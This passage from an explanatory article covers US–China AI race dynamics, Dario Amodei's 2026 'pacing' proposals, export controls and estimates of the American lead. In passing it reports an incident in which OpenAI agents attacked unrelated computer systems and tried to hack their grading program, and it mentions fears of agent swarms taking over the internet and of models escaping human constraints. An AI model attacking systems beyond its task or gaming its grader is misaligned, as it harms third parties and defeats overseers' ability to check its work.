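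In a simplified example with invented numbers, one developer chooses between careful and hasty work, while its rival's system always has a 20% risk of catastrophe.

| Situation and choice | Chance of winning | Risk from own system | Expected value | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race, careful | 50% | 5% | 0.875 − 0.4*e* | 12.5% |
| Close race, hasty | 80% | 20% | 0.8 − 0.16*e* | 20% |
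| Large lead, careful | 90% | 5% | 0.935 − 0.08*e* | 6.5% |
| Large lead, hasty | 95% | 20% | 0.8 − 0.04*e* | 20% |

The first expected value is the sum of two terms. One is the 50% chance of winning times the 95% chance that the system is safe, or 0.475. The other is the 50% chance that the rival wins, times the 80% chance that its system is safe, times 1 − *e*.

In the close race, a developer that does not mind losing to its rival (*e* = 0) does better by being careful. Once *e* exceeds about 0.31, haste becomes the better choice, and the total risk rises from 12.5% to 20%. With a large lead, care is better at every value of *e*, because haste adds only five percentage points to the chance of winning.

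Hostile framing and a secure lead therefore have opposite effects on safety. Describing a Chinese victory as intolerable raises *e*, while a large lead makes *e* matter less. Altman and Amodei call for the lead and use the hostile framing to justify it. The framing does little harm if the lead is already large, but if the gap is only months, it could lead a developer to rush. The relevant lead is over the nearest competitor, which for OpenAI or Anthropic is usually another American company.

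### The risk that the state behind acts first

The example leaves out what a rival might do when it sees it is losing. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the war stayed limited. They point out that Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

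In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close America was, or thought they could still win. If rivals did not understand superintelligence, there would be no reason to race. They would probably notice a project that needs so much energy and equipment. And they would think they could still win only if the race were close, which would leave no margin for safety. If this is right, a lead large enough to allow for caution could also be large enough to provoke an attack.

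They also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The researcher Sihao Huang, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI risk, worried that a Chinese decision-maker who expected permanent American dominance might choose a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

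There is some historical reason to doubt that the trailing state would attack. When the Soviet Union was behind, it spied on the Manhattan Project and tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States did not attack to preserve its monopoly. A government would also have to be very sure of its forecast to risk nuclear retaliation over a technology that did not yet exist. The trailing state therefore seems more likely to steal model weights than to strike, but even a small chance of nuclear war matters a great deal. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI could reduce the danger if Beijing believed it.

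### Was China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the assumption behind all of this, that there are two racers. He adds that many of those who promote the race story stand to gain from it, through investment or looser regulation. His main point, as he wrote in The Wire China, is that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* takes its charge of "fiction" from him.

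In late 2024, a US congressional commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence about China "threadbare". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which names Altman and Amodei among the advocates of racing, argued that no race to AGI had yet begun.

By late 2026 this position was harder to defend. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), describes an escalating "model race" and a narrowing gap between China and the United States. His main example is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. It ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent assessment. The race he describes is about price, energy and whether companies publish their model weights, and it includes Europe, so it still differs from a state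 project to build superintelligence.

Chinese laboratories have moved closer to what Ó hÉigeartaigh said was missing. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), their leaders now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim seems reasonable for early 2025 but no longer describes the companies well.

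The Chinese leadership says it wants both speed and control. In a July 2026 speech, reported in Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), Xi Jinping compared AI to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival.

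According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It is good evidence that people close to the leadership take loss of control seriously, as Tegmark suggested in 2024, but it does not show that China would accept a slowdown. Qing Yuan asks for both firm safety limits and room for industry to experiment, and recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

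### Do the statements themselves cause racing?

China's shift since 2025 is consistent with the critics' argument that American race talk is self-fulfilling, but also with AI simply having become more capable and more profitable. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race whatever America did, and conclude that America should race too instead of trying diplomacy. That claim needs evidence of what China would do if America held back, and critics who blame the speeches need the same kind of evidence.

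The timing suggests that the speeches did not start the competition. China set its 2030 goal in 2017, and the United States introduced sweeping controls on advanced chips in October 2022, both well before Altman's op-ed. At most, the statements of 2024 and later strengthened existing motives.

Commercial competition explains some of the later acceleration. Yang, Liu and Osawa, in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, trace DeepSeek's fundraising to Anthropic's model. A powerful American model would have that effect even if its maker never mentioned China. Racing ahead can also help followers directly, because competitors copy and reverse-engineer what the leader builds, as Lawfare points out.

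One Chinese reaction comes from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose September 2026 blog post went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes his reason for continuing with work that he expects to end his own career: if he slowed down, "other companies' models would develop all the same". He is describing a commercial race that would exist without Amodei. But Liu also says that he stays at DeepSeek because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely. He compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. This is Amodei's argument with the sides reversed, and it corresponds to a very high *e* in the race model.

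Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu in online comments, and believes that Chinese technologists are starting to see the American AI community as driven by anti-Chinese ideology. Comments under a viral post are a poor sample of opinion, and anger does not necessarily make anyone work faster. The hostility has causes besides Amodei's essays. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes the anger that followed.

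Export controls are easier to connect to official mistrust than lab leaders' speeches are. Qing Yuan complains that "certain countries" have repeatedly imposed export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and blames these actions for declining trust between the major powers and for the difficulty of cooperating on military AI and joint risk assessment. China has an obvious interest in ending the controls, so the complaint is not neutral evidence, but it is about policies, not company heads' statements. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing also tend to pay more attention to balance sheets and polls than to American ideals, which suggests that they may discount the speeches.

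Amodei has campaigned for the controls, so his words are not fully separate from the policies. If the controls make China invest more in its own chips, as he conceded they might, his statements contribute to the race to the extent that they influence Washington. But the controls also slow China down. A Chinese engineer argues in a rebuttal to Amodei, translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, that they may change the pace of competition but cannot stop progress. Overall, the controls could therefore speed up the race or slow it down, even if they damage trust.

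A survey experiment could test whether race language makes the public more willing to accept risks. But the critique mainly concerns the people who set budgets and train models, and they are hard to study in a controlled experiment.

The effect of race talk is easier to see in American politics. Lawfare quotes advertisements that promoted a moratorium on state AI laws by warning "we can't let China get the upper hand". OpenAI used a similar argument against state rules in 2025. These arguments are direct attempts to remove constraints on American developers, and they can succeed whether or not China is racing.

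## The 2026 proposal to slow down without losing the lead

Amodei asked for a substantial slowdown eight months after calling one untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he argued for pacing but still opposed halting training or technical progress.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

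Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, probably influenced the timing. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached an audience of 100 million within two days. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, called Coxon correct and said the company did not yet have a plan. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo, 2026).

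Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Current models can do these things, and he believed even an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. That figure matters because he also set a limit on how much time American companies could take.

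### The three steps

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei's precedent was the supervisors who work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
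3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Evaluators make a promise to slow down easier to believe, but the companies would first have to decide what they were promising. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that the industry has no agreed standard for "paced" development. A standard could set thresholds for capability, limit the computation used for research, or restrict how much a company spends on new systems compared with running existing ones. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI research, but Singer says the science of verification is still at an early stage.

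### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei wrote that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Amodei argued that if the companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and even if they escaped harm, they could dominate democracies militarily.

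He therefore asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted better security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation. Yet he accepted that global pacing would require China's cooperation.

The table illustrates the limit with a simple calculation of how long China would take to draw level if it kept advancing at the speed American developers would reach without pacing.

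| American pace | Six-month lead | Eighteen-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6 months | 18 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 36 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 72 months |
| **Total delay gained** | **6 months** | **18 months** |

Slowing down gently makes the lead last longer, but the total delay still equals the lead. An eighteen-month lead would provide the year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment research, but a six-month lead would not. Using the whole lead would leave the two countries level. If American developers wanted to keep a three-month lead, they could delay by only three months if they started six months ahead, or fifteen if they started eighteen months ahead.

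Export controls change the result by slowing China. If a shortage of chips held China to 80% of full American speed, American developers could also work at 80% indefinitely without losing ground. If they worked at half speed instead, a six-month lead would last 20 months, and their progress would be delayed by 10 months. The controls therefore serve Amodei's plan, although they make its third step harder to negotiate.

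An agreement could remove the limit, since the gap does not shrink if both countries slow equally, but it would also keep China in second place. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it there permanently. They think the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get an agreement.

### How large is the lead?

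The gap between American and Chinese models seems closer to six months than to eighteen. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind American ones. In October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American lead in research and development at a few months. These estimates are imprecise, partly because the most advanced American models are often unreleased.

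The gap in computing capacity is much larger. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, so the United States could run roughly nine times as much AI in its economy and military even if the two countries' models were equally good.

Parrack argues that this advantage makes pacing feasible. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computation of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because research does not speed up in proportion to computation. The American developer could then match the Chinese developer's research speed with less than a third of its own computation and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

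On these figures, China would advance at about 53% of full American speed, so American developers could slow almost by half and keep their lead. But if they had held such an advantage since May 2025, when Senator Schmitt put the gap at two to six months, the lead should have grown by about eight months by October 2026, and it apparently did not. The advantage may be recent, since computation speeds up research more as AI does more of the research, or Chinese developers may be making up the difference by copying. Parrack also considers the objections that China could pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, that the export controls could stop working, and that the United States could lose its lead by accident.

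In July, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, which copies capabilities from other models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In early September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusation was groundless and that many AI companies use distillation (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

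Shultz considers distillation a commercial problem that Amodei presents as a threat to national security. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping it, but distillation also affects how far American companies can safely slow down. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy and slow them down too. Pacing would then reduce the American lead by less than the table suggests. This dependence would also weaken Amodei's warning that China would pull ahead, since a developer that only copies can catch up but not take the lead.

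Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "lead" is too vague for such a rule. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or more AI in its factories. Bauschard thinks an advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, and when it lasts beyond the next model release. He also notes that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes it would obey the Chinese state. Amodei could answer that either outcome would be bad. Still, if loss of control is likely, being ahead has less military value for both countries.

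### Support from rivals and opposition from two governments

*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Amodei's competitors Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should be slower. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours. Altman's endorsement was a considerable change, because sixteen months earlier he had told the Senate that he wanted regulation that would not slow companies down. It did not commit OpenAI to any particular pace, and it did not mean giving up on American leadership, since the international forum he had proposed in July was to be led by the United States.

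Beijing objected mainly to the China passage. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", even though it was a company head's personal essay. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

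In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei gave a small example in a CBS News interview, saying the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. Unlike such a ban, a joint slowdown depends on who is ahead, because any delay gives China time to catch up or the United States time to consolidate its lead.

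The hostile language may also make cooperation harder. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The adviser admits that the study did not cover political leaders. Singer thinks Beijing's reaction reflects current rivalry and could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China's security minister had already called for faster work on managing AI risks, and the *Qiushi* essay in November would go further. Amodei's suggestion that Chinese projects would take risks that American ones were carefully preventing therefore looks too simple. It also flatters the American companies, given the incident that prompted his essay.

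President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The criticism that the plan helps China would be fair if American companies slowed without regard to China, which Amodei's limit was meant to prevent. The criticism is stronger if nobody can measure the lead well enough to know when to speed up again.

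Trump's position matters more than the commentary because the second step depends on the federal government. Leicht says the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and then bind companies that refuse to take part. Some people also argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating at all.

Other critics objected to Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A common slowdown could help preserve its position, and Amodei himself wrote that companies could slow down without "sacrificing commercial advantage". But Amodei had also asked governments to require embedded evaluators, so he was not proposing self-regulation alone. Karpf's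 objection applies most strongly to the limits on progress, which the companies would negotiate among themselves.

### The summit and the accord

The Trump administration was more willing to talk to China than to slow American companies. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two sides had discussed guardrails and a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said then that China wanted to talk because the United States was in the lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This supports Amodei's view that a lead gives Washington bargaining power, though Bessent had an obvious reason to say it.

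Xi's state visit to the United States in late September produced another small step, with the White House announcing measures to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage more cooperation. The hotline could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for instance, an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

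The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to Amodei's first step. He wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", referring to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. Advocacy is weaker than the legal requirement he had asked for, and he was still asking for one after the accord.

### The second essay and its effect on speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. This directly targets the feedback loop of self-improvement, because a model can speed up research inside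 a company long before the public can use it.

Amodei continued to reject a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answered worries about China by saying America had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and by backing three export-control bills. He also wanted US states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws, which OpenAI had asked Washington to override in 2025.

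Amodei conceded that Anthropic speeds up the field by being ahead, but argued that a leading company can also spread good safety practices more effectively, because rivals copy whatever attracts recruits and customers. Mowshowitz answered that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that the benefit doesn't justify this if its own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate".

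*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes two commitments by Anthropic. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It would also delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model gives these median delays, all of them very uncertain:

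| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

The last delay is short because research continues while the training run is on hold. Even the legal version would use up less than a six-month lead, so Amodei's limit would allow considerably more slowing than he has proposed in detail.

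By early December the first step had made the most progress. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had announced agreements with four outside assessors. There was no binding limit on progress among companies in democracies, and no agreement with China to slow down. Anthropic gave up time by delaying, but by Lifland's estimate the delay was too small to noticeably affect the industry's overall pace.

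OpenAI lost more time, though not because it had promised to slow down. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed it by weeks to months. He argues that careful development might be no slower overall, because rushing can cause such delays. OpenAI said in November that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. But a company that delays a release can keep using the model in its own research, so later releases are weak evidence of slower progress.

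Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have American developers proceed as slowly as they could without losing to China. This last resort is close to Amodei's starting point. The weakness of pausing first is that it uses up the lead while the talks continue. With a six-month lead, negotiators would have less time to reach an agreement covering all of frontier AI than they took to agree on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.
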